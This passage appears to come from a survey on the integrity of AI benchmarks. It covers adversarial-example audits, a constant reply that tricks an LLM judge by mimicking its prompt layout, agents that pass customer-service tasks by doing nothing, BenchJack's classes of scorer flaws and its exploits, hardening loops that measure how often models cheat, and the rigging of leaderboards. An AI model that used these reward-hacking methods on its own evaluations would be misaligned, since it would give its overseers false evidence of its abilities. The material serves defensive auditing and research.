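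In the other response in Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Levent Doğan agrees with the medalists about understanding but blames mathematicians for the incentives. Universities count papers and citations, and journals compete for results. Doğan finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently, and he thinks the medalists wasted a chance to demand reform. The criticism is fair, because the declaration asks little of universities or journals. Since mathematicians set some of these incentives themselves, they could change those without waiting for the AI companies.

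### Proposals for what to reward instead

Six days before the declaration, Tao (2026) proposed that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight instead of the first to solve a problem. This would reward something closer to what the medalists want. But a company can easily call something an insight, and no program can check that claim. A judge might have to wait to see whether other people use the idea on other problems. The unit-distance proof would have passed that test within days, but most of the October papers would not have passed it yet.

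Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, wants universities and journals to give credit for what he calls motivated explanations. In *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), he defines them by contrast with proofs:

| | Proof | Motivated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Usually come first | Come only after the problem that they address |
| False steps | Not allowed | Often useful, if the author then corrects them |
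| What it explains | Why a theorem is true | Also why it is the right theorem to ask about |

A reader can judge an explanation by asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from. Sanderson concedes that the answer is less definite than a proof checker's and that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations", but he thinks it is definite enough for practical use. As an example of neglected work, he cites the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a guide to the whole field that took up about half of Gowers's working time for five years. Gowers has said that he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without a Fields Medal.

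Once careers depended on such explanations, people would have a reason to write ones that only feel convincing, and AI models could produce many of them. Voters on Chatbot Arena already favor long and well-formatted answers. A reader's feeling of having understood is also only a proxy. Organizers could test whether readers understood an idea by asking them to apply it to a related problem they haven't seen, much as a fresh set of questions tests a language model. This would be slow and require expert readers, but it would measure understanding, which polished writing alone can't provide.

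Huiberts's proposal needs no new measure, because it enforces a duty that mathematicians already accept. Anyone who proves a theorem must explain what they did, including which steps are new and which are well known. If an earlier author explained an important idea badly, the next author to use it should explain it better. A journal sends back a paper that fails to do this, and the ideas don't enter the accepted literature until the author fixes it. Huiberts writes that OpenAI's papers are "easy rejects" by that standard. They lack proper attribution and are extremely hard to follow, and some contain serious errors. Huiberts adds that ChatGPT users had already found some of the results and were writing them up properly when OpenAI published first.

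Huiberts also argues that experts would soon have found similar results, perhaps within two months. If so, the early release gained mathematics little time, and it took away the credit that would have rewarded those experts for a careful explanation. The proposal's weakness is that a journal's rejection has little effect on a company whose reward comes from the announcement. The duty would bind AI companies only if the people who publicize their results or keep lists of solved problems treated a problem as unfinished until somebody had explained the solution.

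## Attacking a benchmark to find its flaws before models do

In most of the cases so far, people discovered a benchmark's flaw only after a developer or a model had exploited it. The alternative is an adversarial audit, in which someone deliberately tries to score highly on a benchmark without doing its tasks, to find and repair its flaws. The best precedent comes from image recognition, where researchers repeatedly found that a defense could do well against known attacks but fail against one designed specifically for it.

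### Attacks fitted to the defense

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The change can be too small for a person to see. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually let the attacker shift each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly however the attacker alters them within that limit.

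Nobody can check every possible change to a picture, so researchers run an attack program and count the pictures on which the attack fails. This method can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it, because a weak attack misses changes that a stronger one would find. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and an attack fools it on 300 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 60%. If another attack then fools it on 100 of the remaining 600 pictures, the true figure is at most 50%.

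Most attacks use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attack program changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Some defenses stopped this by rounding the pixel values before classifying the picture. A tiny change then usually leaves the rounded picture the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the program no direction in which to change the pixels. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist, but this kind of attack can't find them.

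Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on various kinds of unusable gradients. When a defense included a step such as rounding, they ran the full defense to classify a picture but ignored that step when calculating the gradient. Rounding hardly changes a picture, so the resulting gradient was still good enough to guide the attack. With this and similar methods, they completely defeated six of the seven defenses, cutting robust accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh. The two defenses with usable gradients kept 47% and 15%.

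They also list signs that a good result comes from a weak attack rather than a strong classifier. For example, if an attacker may change a picture without limit, every classifier should fail on every picture. If a classifier still gets some right, the attack is defective.

An adaptive attack is one designed for the specific defense being tested. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 of the recent defenses they chose to attack, although almost all had already passed an adaptive test. They used only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without working out how to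 adapt it to their own.

Both studies assumed an attacker who knows exactly how the defense works. Cryptographers have long assumed the same about ciphers, where the enemy is taken to know everything but the key. This standard is strict, but a defense that fails it may be safe only until someone reads the code. It is also hard to show that a defense meets the standard because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, the defender has to rule out every possible attack, while an attacker needs to find only one that works.

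### Standard tests for defenses and attacks

Defenses are hard to compare on a leaderboard if each one needs its own attack. As a compromise, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tests every model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. It flags results that may be unreliable. Outsiders can also submit adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found next to the AutoAttack figure.

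The leaderboard also excludes defenses that a standard attack can't test properly, such as those with zero gradients or random steps. Some of these defenses might be good, but Croce and colleagues exclude them because they consider a reliable score more important than openness to every method.

The combination seems to have worked reasonably well for the models it covers. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models in an early version, additional attacks lowered the standard figure by at most 0.06 percentage points. But those attacks came from the models' own developers, who had less reason than a rival to look hard for a successful one.

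A reliable score for each model also doesn't show which training method is best. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, object that RobustBench's entries differ in design, training time and the use of synthetic pictures. When they compared more than twenty methods under equal conditions, the choice of attack changed which of two methods scored higher. A fast method called LIET beat a slower standard method by 56.7% to 55.1% against a simple ten-step attack, but the slower method led by 50.5% to 50.0% against AutoAttack.

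The attacks need testing too. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each the same number of queries to the classifier. For every picture, they recorded the smallest change with which each attack succeeded, and took the smallest of all as the best known result. An attack's score on one classifier then works out as

optimality = (L − a) / (L − b)

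Here a is the average change the attack needed, b is the average of the best known results, and L is the largest of those best results. A failure counts as L. If L is 10, b is 4 and an attack needs 5.5 on average, its optimality is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Only a few attacks clearly outperformed the rest. Different implementations of the same attack could give quite different results, and five implementations contained programming errors. A researcher who tested a defense with one of the faulty versions could have concluded that the defense was robust when the attack had failed because of a bug.

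An optimality of 1 means only that no other attack in the collection did better. If all 102 missed the same weakness, the score would not reveal it.

Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defenses. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could carry out such attacks. One agent broke 75% of defenses written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. With a stronger model, the figures were 54% and 21%. These results, from March 2025, showed that automation was possible but unreliable, and agents have improved greatly since.

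### A constant reply and an agent that does nothing

In image recognition, researchers use attacks to test a classifier. A benchmark audit instead attacks the benchmark, to find out whether a system without the intended ability can get a high score.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked benchmarks in which an AI model judges the answers. They used the dummy model that Fodor describes, which gives every instruction the same reply. Replies that merely asked for a good grade won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge. But a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions caused the judge to misidentify the text it was supposed to compare. The researchers then used an automated search to improve the reply.

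| Benchmark | Constant reply | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Keeping the test questions secret would not have helped, because the researchers developed the reply on a different, public set of instructions. To discourage models from gaming the benchmark with long answers, AlpacaEval adjusts win rates for length. The constant reply was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

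Anyone who read a few of the replies would have noticed the trick, and the judge is now well out of date. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone cheating could use a language model to write less obvious versions. They didn't test that, so the experiment is much better evidence about the scorers than about the leaderboards of 2024.

Agents can also get credit for doing nothing. τ-bench tests agents on customer service tasks, and some of its airline customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is that nothing changes, so an agent that gives only empty replies passes these tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

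They set two conditions for a sound benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. Task validity fails when the empty agent succeeds without knowing anything about airline rules. Outcome validity fails when a wrong repair passes a project's tests.

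The researchers developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from these conditions and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in how they reported results. These flaws could misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write programs for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because it ran them on too narrow a range of inputs. On WebArena, a test of web browsing, errors in comparing text inflated performance by 5.2%. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, without completing any task.

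The SWE-Lancer result shows what cheating could achieve, while the KernelBench figure is an estimate of the error in ordinary scores. Zhu and colleagues also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, while it was in development. This reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

A checklist takes expert time for every new benchmark and every revision. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated the work with BenchJack, a program that directs an AI coding agent to attack a benchmark. They began by collecting past incidents of reward hacking, including IQuest-Coder-V1's copying from stored project history, and sorted the causes into eight classes:

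| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent works in the same environment as the scorer and can interfere with it |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the solutions, in its own files or online |
| Remote code execution | The scorer runs text from the agent as a program |
| Prompt injection | An AI judge can mistake part of an answer for instructions |
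| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts any answer that contains the right word or number |
| Gaps in scoring logic | The scorer checks something other than success, or treats its own crash as a pass |
| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer relies on a log or result file that the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't require, such as full control of the machine |

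Flaws in different classes can combine. For example, unnecessary internet access does no harm if there is nothing useful to find, but it is a serious flaw if the answers are online.

The researchers turned the classes into 30 yes-or-no questions for people who build benchmarks. Six of the seven groups of questions cover isolation, the handling of an agent's input, AI judges, the matching of answers, scoring logic and permissions. The seventh covers whether someone has attacked the whole process before release. Some of the checks take little effort. One is to run an agent that gives an empty reply to every task, which would have exposed the problem in τ-bench. Another is to confirm that the scorer doesn't silently leave crashed runs out of the total. A reviewer should also consider what would happen if the agent controlled each thing the scorer reads.

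BenchJack works through similar questions in three stages:

1. **Mapping.** The coding agent finds the programs that run and score the benchmark, lists every task, and marks each point where the agent's output reaches the scorer.
2. **Scanning.** It searches for flaws in each of the eight classes and records the location, severity and affected tasks of each. Conventional tools help with flaws that have a recognizable pattern in the code, but they mostly miss errors of logic.
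3. **Building an exploit.** It writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without solving anything, runs it, and revises it until it works on as many tasks as possible.

The last stage matters because a suspected flaw is easier to confirm by checking a score than by reading code. But anyone who runs a benchmark on their own computer could edit the result, which would prove nothing about the test. Wang and colleagues therefore count an exploit only if it runs the benchmark through its official starting point, with a standard or minimal agent that hasn't changed the benchmark beforehand. The exploit may also use only information that a model could see and actions it could take during the test.

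At least one exploit, on WebArena, seems to stretch these rules. A simple program replaced the model under test and also answered the questions meant for the AI judge. For some tasks, a substitute website supplied the content the scorer checked for. A real model would not normally control its judge or the website, so the perfect WebArena score probably overstates what a model could do by itself.

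### Results on ten benchmarks

The main measure is the hackable-task ratio, the share of a benchmark's tasks that can be passed without being solved. BenchJack found working exploits for all ten benchmarks that the researchers chose, and nearly perfect ones for nine. An AI coding agent then tried to repair each benchmark, and BenchJack attacked it again:

| Benchmark | Original | After one repair | After three repairs |
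|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | not tried |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | under 10% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | not tried |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | not tried |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | not tried |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | not tried |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | not tried |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | under 10% |

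Wang and colleagues summarize the results for the four benchmarks with three repairs as a drop from near 100% to under 10%. That is accurate for three of them, but AgentBench started at 33% because the exploit worked on only one of its task types.

The audit reported 219 distinct flaws, but that count is a poor measure of how vulnerable the benchmarks were. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. One isolation failure can raise the share of exploitable tasks to 100%, while dozens of single-task flaws barely change it. Some of the 219 flaws also cannot be exploited on their own.

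### Why some repairs held

After one repair, nearly all of the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones that got past most of the repairs. On SkillsBench, for example, the repaired benchmark deleted suspicious files only if they were small, so larger ones survived. An auditor who tested only the original exploits would have declared the benchmarks fixed, as developers of image defenses had done after testing an old attack.

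Repairs were most likely to hold when the scorer's evidence came from somewhere the agent could not alter. On Terminal-Bench, the agent and the scorer shared an environment that the agent fully controlled, so it could interfere with any safeguard there. The SWE-bench Pro repair moved the program that interprets test results out of the agent's environment and cut off internet access.

After one repair, 171 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro were still hackable. All of them were among the 266 tasks from Python projects, so 64% of the Python tasks remained hackable. None of the tasks in other languages did, because that kind of exploit didn't apply to them.

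Some flaws come from the choice of tasks. MLE-bench uses old Kaggle competitions whose data are public, so an agent with internet access can recover the answers even if the scorer is secure. OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer, includes tasks that can't be done and gives agents credit for saying so. The first fix required an agent to act before giving up, but not to explain why the task was impossible, so 29 of these tasks remained hackable.

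The figure for FrontierSWE after repair is less certain than the others. The real task environments were unavailable, so the researchers used a minimal substitute in which some scoring programs stopped early because files were missing.

Auditors must also check that honest solutions still pass, because a scorer that rejects every answer has a hackable-task ratio of zero. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, included this check in their own loop of attack and repair. They first move the scorer to a separate environment that receives only the files it needs. One AI agent, which can see the scorer's code, then attacks it, and another proposes a repair. The repair must pass a review, and the repaired scorer must accept known honest solutions. The task must also remain solvable for a fresh agent that hasn't seen the answer.

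A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, ran the loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The researchers then had stronger models work honestly or try to cheat. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 5:

| Kind of attempt | Original | Scorer moved | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Cheating without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating with hints from known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
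| Cheating with the scorer's code in view | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Hints from known exploits helped greatly on the original benchmark but were worse than no hints afterwards, presumably because they led the model to try methods that no longer worked. By the image researchers' standard, the last row matters most, and its 63% success rate means the benchmark is still easy to cheat. But that standard is demanding for an ordinary test, in which nobody asks the model to cheat or shows it the scorer.

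The checks on honest work were worth including. In a simpler version, the researchers collected up to 15 attacks and made a single repair. Without the checks, Opus 5's success rate at honest work dropped from 94.4% to 83.0%. With them, it was 93.8%, but cheating with the code in view succeeded 83.3% of the time instead of 72.5%. The version without checks had looked more secure partly because it rejected good answers.

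### What an audit can miss

Every hackable-task ratio is a lower bound because another attacker may find more successful attacks. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound for the same reason. The Berkeley researchers' exploits scored 73% on OSWorld in April 2026, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). The figure in the BenchJack study a month later was 100%.

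The attacker's knowledge matters as much as its skill. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) found that leading models could cheat on 16% of 1,968 command-line tasks under realistic constraints. Zeng and colleagues later asked three models to cheat without showing them the scorer's code, and the models succeeded on 22% of 1,860 tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks (53%), compared with 100% on Terminal-Bench for BenchJack, which reads the scorer's code before it attacks.

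BenchJack's failure to find more exploits on WebArena or OSWorld shows only that one coding agent found no more with limited effort. Claude Code both searched for exploits and made the repairs, so it may have overlooked the same flaws in both roles. The eight classes of flaws come from past incidents, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of evaluation may have flaws that fit none of them.

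### From a possible cheat to a false score

BenchJack shows that benchmarks can be exploited, but not that any published score was false. Wang and colleagues write that they haven't shown leading models using these exploits in normal runs, and that a model might find some of them hard to devise. A model that used the SWE-bench Verified exploit on every task would have scored 100%. The best score in early 2026 was 80.9%, which is evidence that no leading model was doing this. Learning how often models cheat requires reading the records of real runs, as CAISI and Dreadnode did.

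The ratio does limit how much of a score could be false. If an audit has found every hackable task, then

honestly earned score ≥ published score − hackable-task ratio

If a model scores 60% on a benchmark with a ratio of 10%, it must have earned at least 50 points. If the ratio is 100%, the whole score could be unearned, and readers have to trust that neither the developer nor the model cheated. Repairing a benchmark is therefore useful even if nobody has cheated on it yet.

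Scores can also be too high without any exploit, when a test accepts incomplete work. *TestJack* (2026) looks for such cases by auditing solutions instead of benchmarks. It writes new tests for each solution from the task's stated requirements and checks those tests against the reference answer. Of 4,487 passing solutions by leading models across five coding benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) violated a requirement. Counting them as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Three of the five benchmarks, including DeepSWE, had been built to avoid weak tests.

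This is closer to an adaptive attack than a fixed set of tests can be, since the examiner sees the solution before deciding how to test it. It is also better evidence about real scores than BenchJack's exploits, because the models were trying to do the tasks. It may be too strict if a new test enforces a detail that the person who wrote the task would not have cared about.

Publishing an audit is risky because it shows developers and models how to cheat. Wang and colleagues concede that people could use BenchJack to game public leaderboards or attack the computers that run them. They argue that the benefit outweighs this risk if benchmark makers run the audit early and fix the flaws they find. The official Terminal-Bench repository has already adopted an earlier version of Zeng and colleagues' loop to audit its tasks.

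Neither kind of audit can show that the tasks represent the underlying problem, even when models solve them without cheating. A benchmark of a thousand easy sums in a perfectly isolated environment would have a hackable-task ratio of zero, but a high score on it would still be poor evidence of mathematical ability. The matrix300 speed-up would also have passed an audit, because it was genuine.

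## Rankings that are costly to rig and tests kept partly secret

Auditors with a tool like BenchJack can help an organizer stop models from passing a test without doing its tasks, but they can't stop a developer from training a model on the test questions, because that model does answer them. The two main defenses against this are to combine the results of many tests, so that a developer would have to train on most of them to cheat, and to keep the questions secret.

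### Training on a test as a bribe

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark with several tests as an election. The tests are the voters, the models are the candidates, and each test ranks the models by their scores. The rule that combines the results, such as a plain average, is the voting system. A developer who trains a model on one test moves it up that test's ranking without changing the order of the other models, just as a bribed voter moves one candidate up the ballot. Election theorists call this shift bribery, and their results apply to any rule that uses only the order of the models on each test.

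Instance-level robustness is the smallest number of tests on which a developer must train a given model for it to rank first. It depends on the model, every model's scores and the rule for combining those scores, and it is zero for a model that already ranks first.

Mean win rate is one rule that uses only the order of the models on each test. It is the share of rivals that a model beats on each test, averaged over the tests. Without ties, it ranks models exactly as the Borda count does, an old voting method that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must pay to train on each test. Gordienko and colleagues prove that deciding whether training on some set of tests within the budget would put the model first is NP-hard under both rules. Unless P equals NP, no method can solve every such problem in time that grows only moderately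 with the number of tests and models.

This gives little protection in practice, because it concerns the worst cases on large benchmarks. A benchmark with 24 tests has about 17 million possible selections, and an ordinary computer can try them all. Gordienko and colleagues used standard software to find exact answers for thousands of models. A cheating developer also needs only a selection that works, even if another would take less effort. If the benchmark score is a plain average and every test takes the same effort to rig, even the selection requiring the least effort is easy to find. The developer starts with the test where the model has the most room to improve and works down the list.

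### An example with five tests

Suppose three models take five tests. L is the leader, T is the model whose developer wants to cheat, and M is a bystander.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Average | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| T | 50 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 66 | 30% |
| M | 55 | 65 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 65 | 20% |

Training on a test raises T's score on it to 100. The developer starts with the tests where T is weakest:

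| T trains on | T's average | L's average | T's win rate | L's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 76 | 80 | 50% | 90% |
| Tests 1 and 2 | 84 | 80 | 70% | 80% |
| Tests 1, 2 and 3 | 90 | 80 | 80% | 70% |

T passes L's average after training on two tests but needs three under mean win rate. At the start L has 10 wins and T has 3, so T must close a gap of 7. Training on test 1 or 2 closes it by 3, because T gains two wins and L loses one. Training on any other test closes it by 2, so no pair of tests can close more than 6.

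T's 20-point lead on each test it was trained on makes up for its deficits elsewhere under the plain average, but under mean win rate a 20-point lead counts no more than a one-point lead.

### Results for two real benchmarks

Gordienko and colleagues calculated the robustness of two benchmarks, taking every model in turn as the one to promote. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 24 reasoning tests, with scores for 4,507 models from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For MMLU they treated each of the 57 subjects as a test and used scores for 22 models from HELM, a Stanford project that evaluates language models. These are the median numbers of tests needed to reach first place:

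| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tests) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tests.

On BIG-Bench Hard, mean win rate is much harder to rig than an average score, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the leader averages 72 points and beats 95% of its rivals, while the model to promote scores 40 on every test and beats half of its rivals. A perfect score on a trained test is 28 points above the leader's average, so the model can overtake the leader by training on 13 tests. Under mean win rate, first place on a test is only 5 percentage points above the leader's average, which does little to offset the other tests, so the model needs to train on 22.

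But the median describes a middling model, and few developers of middling models would try to cheat their way to first place, so the results for strong models matter more. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models (about 44) could reach the top with five tests or fewer under the plain average, compared with 0.49% (about 22) under mean win rate. Pairwise majority did better than either, with about 15 models. On MMLU, the shares were 14% (three models) under the plain average and 5% (one model) under mean win rate. Both MMLU counts include the leader, which needs no training, so two challengers could have taken first place under the plain average and none under mean win rate, though a sample of 22 models is small.

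Gordienko and colleagues deliberately assume that cheating works very well. Training gives the model a perfect score on each chosen test without lowering its scores on the others, and rival developers don't respond. In practice, training on leaked questions may bring only part of that gain, so a cheat might need to train on more tests. However, they also assume that training on one test never helps on another. MMLU's subjects all use the same multiple-choice format, so practice on some would probably help with the rest, and a cheat might need fewer.

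Adding tests also protects a benchmark only if each one makes training on the tests more expensive or easier to detect. Gordienko and colleagues argue that each one does both. But anyone can download all of MMLU at once, and a developer willing to train on 16 of its subjects may as well train on all 57. Having many tests would protect a benchmark better if different organizations each held some of them and kept them private.

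### What a ranking by wins leaves out

Ranking models by wins ignores the size of each lead. A model that beats another by one point on three tests and loses by 40 points on two ranks higher, though most buyers would want the other one. Small random differences between close scores can also change the order.

Another weakness of mean win rate is that a developer can raise one model's rank by entering a second model. In the example with five tests, suppose T's developer has trained it on tests 1 and 2 only, so L still leads by 80% to 70%. The developer now enters N, which scores 90 on those two tests and 60 on the others. N beats L twice and never beats T. With three rivals each, T wins 12 of its 15 comparisons and L wins 11, so T takes first place at 80% to 73%. Adding N reverses the order of T and L even though their own scores stay the same, which can't happen with a plain average.

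Election theorists call adding candidates to change an election's outcome "strategic nomination", and have long known that the Borda count is vulnerable to it. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that the Bradley-Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses, has the same weakness. In tests on a sample of Arena votes, extra candidates, dishonest votes and carefully chosen questions could each move models substantially in the ranking with little effort. Nobody tried these methods on the live site, and the main results assume that a dishonest voter can recognize the models.

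HELM's organizers first ranked models by mean win rate, because their tests used different kinds of scores that they couldn't sensibly average. In 2025 they switched to an average score for a newer benchmark, partly because win rates depend on which other models are on the list. Under pairwise majority, the order of two models doesn't depend on the others, but the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gordienko and colleagues found that such cycles did not affect first place on either benchmark, because one model beat every other.

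### When developers respond to one another

Developers respond when a rival climbs a leaderboard. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models benchmarking as a game in which the benchmark's designer first announces how the evaluation will work. The developers then decide, all at the same time, how much effort to put into preparing for that particular test. They know how good all the models are, but the designer doesn't. Each developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of its effort, while the designer wants the ranking to match ability.

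Game theorists ask whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Chen and colleagues prove that any equilibrium here ranks the models by ability, and that nobody in it spends anything on test-specific preparation. But an equilibrium exists only if this holds for every two neighbors in the ranking:

cost of overtaking ≥ reward for the higher rank − reward for the lower rank

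Suppose first place is worth 10 units of effort more than second, and the developer of the weaker model, B, can overtake the stronger model, A, with 2 units of preparation for the benchmark. If neither developer is preparing, B's will start. A's developer then does just enough to retake the lead, and B's does a little more. Once another step would bring B's total effort above 10 units, its developer gives up and does no preparation. A's developer is then doing more than it needs to and cuts back, so B can again overtake A with little effort, and the cycle restarts.

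The model therefore predicts an accurate ranking when moving up brings little reward or takes a great deal of effort. Otherwise it predicts an endless contest, but it does not predict how wrong the ranking will be at any moment. Chen and colleagues state more broadly that current benchmarks have no equilibrium. That claim depends on first place being worth more than the effort needed to take it, which they do not measure, though it seems a fair assumption for a leaderboard that investors watch.

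Their remedy, described earlier, is to give every model the same training for a test before it takes the test. Each further round of training helps less, so a developer who then wants to overtake a rival has to do much more extra training. They estimated the effect with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on a test of commonsense reasoning. Without common training, 18 additional training steps were enough to change the ranking. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken 384,668 additional steps.

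Chen and colleagues got the second figure by extrapolating to more than 100 times their longest training run. The models also differed widely in ability, as each had at least twice as many parameters as the next smaller one. Two leading models of nearly equal ability would be much easier to swap in the ranking. The proofs don't account for luck in the scores or uncertainty about rivals, which Chen and colleagues name as topics for future work.

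### When a test covers only part of what matters

Even an accurate ranking can misdirect developers. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) extends this line of work and finds that a shared benchmark can push competing developers to invest in the same capabilities. This is harmful if the benchmark omits something important. Chen and colleagues cannot address this problem because they treat ability as a single quantity that the test measures.

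In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, facing a developer who may know more. Suppose mathematics, programming, law and medicine matter equally, but the evaluator has tests only for the first two. The developer has 12 units of effort, and its model's score in a subject is 10 times the square root of the effort spent on that subject.

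| | Effort per subject | Scores | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator publishes its two tests | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 24.5, 24.5, 0, 0 | 12.2 |
| The developer thinks any subject may come up | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 17.3 in each | 17.3 |

With secret tests, the model is better for society, even though its reported score falls from 24.5 to 17.3. The evaluator can't test law or medicine, but it gets this result as long as the developer believes it might.

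Truong and colleagues prove that no published, fixed set of tests can guarantee the best outcome if it leaves anything out. If the evaluator instead draws one secret task at random, the loss to society is at most

4 × B × d

Here B is the largest possible difference in score between two models on any task. The distance d, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how far the developer's guess about what the evaluator will test is from what matters to society. Since the loss can't exceed B anyway, the guarantee is informative only when the guess is quite close, with d below one quarter.

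A single task also gives a very noisy score, so evaluators use more than one. Over repeated rounds, the developer learns what never comes up. If there are 400 possible tasks and the evaluator reveals 20 a week, a similar guarantee stops guaranteeing anything in the seventh week. Writing new questions on the same subjects doesn't help, because the developer has learned which subjects to ignore. The evaluator has to find out what its tests miss, for instance from reports of failures in use, and add tests for it.

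In a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the evaluator could test only four of eight skills. The loss kept growing if the evaluator never added new coverage, and it grew faster when more tasks were revealed per round. With new coverage, the loss rose and then shrank. Revealing many tasks and updating rarely was the worst combination, and Truong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks work this way by default.

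This model has only one developer, so it predicts effort rather than rankings. If several developers behaved the same way, a ranking on secret tests would reflect broad ability as long as none of them could tell what the evaluator leaves out. Neither model combines competition with incomplete tests, though real leaderboards have both.

### Private questions and a public design

Keeping a benchmark secret makes it harder to game but also harder to criticize. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose separating a benchmark's content from its design. They would keep the content, mainly the questions and answers, private and change it often, while publishing the design, which explains what the benchmark measures and gives evidence that it does so.

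The College Board keeps current questions for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, confidential, but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US standards institute NIST tests face recognition programs on pictures that it often keeps private even after testing, but it publishes its methods and detailed results, including differences in error rates between demographic groups. NIST's secrecy is easier to accept because it sells no face recognition software. Scale AI's private SEAL leaderboards require more trust, because Scale also supplies training data to AI developers, and that data may resemble its tests.

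A secret test of a model that runs on its developer's computers is fully secret only the first time, because the organizer must send the developer every question in full. The developer can store the questions and train the next model on them. Exam questions for people are easier to protect, since students forget most of what they read and few of them publish it.

Truong and colleagues are less clear about whether the rule that combines the results should be public. They count it as content, which they want to keep private, but they also call for scoring methods to be public. Publishing the rule seems better. Developers might learn which tests count most, but if the weights were hidden, an organizer could set them after seeing the results and so choose the winner.

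### PeerBench

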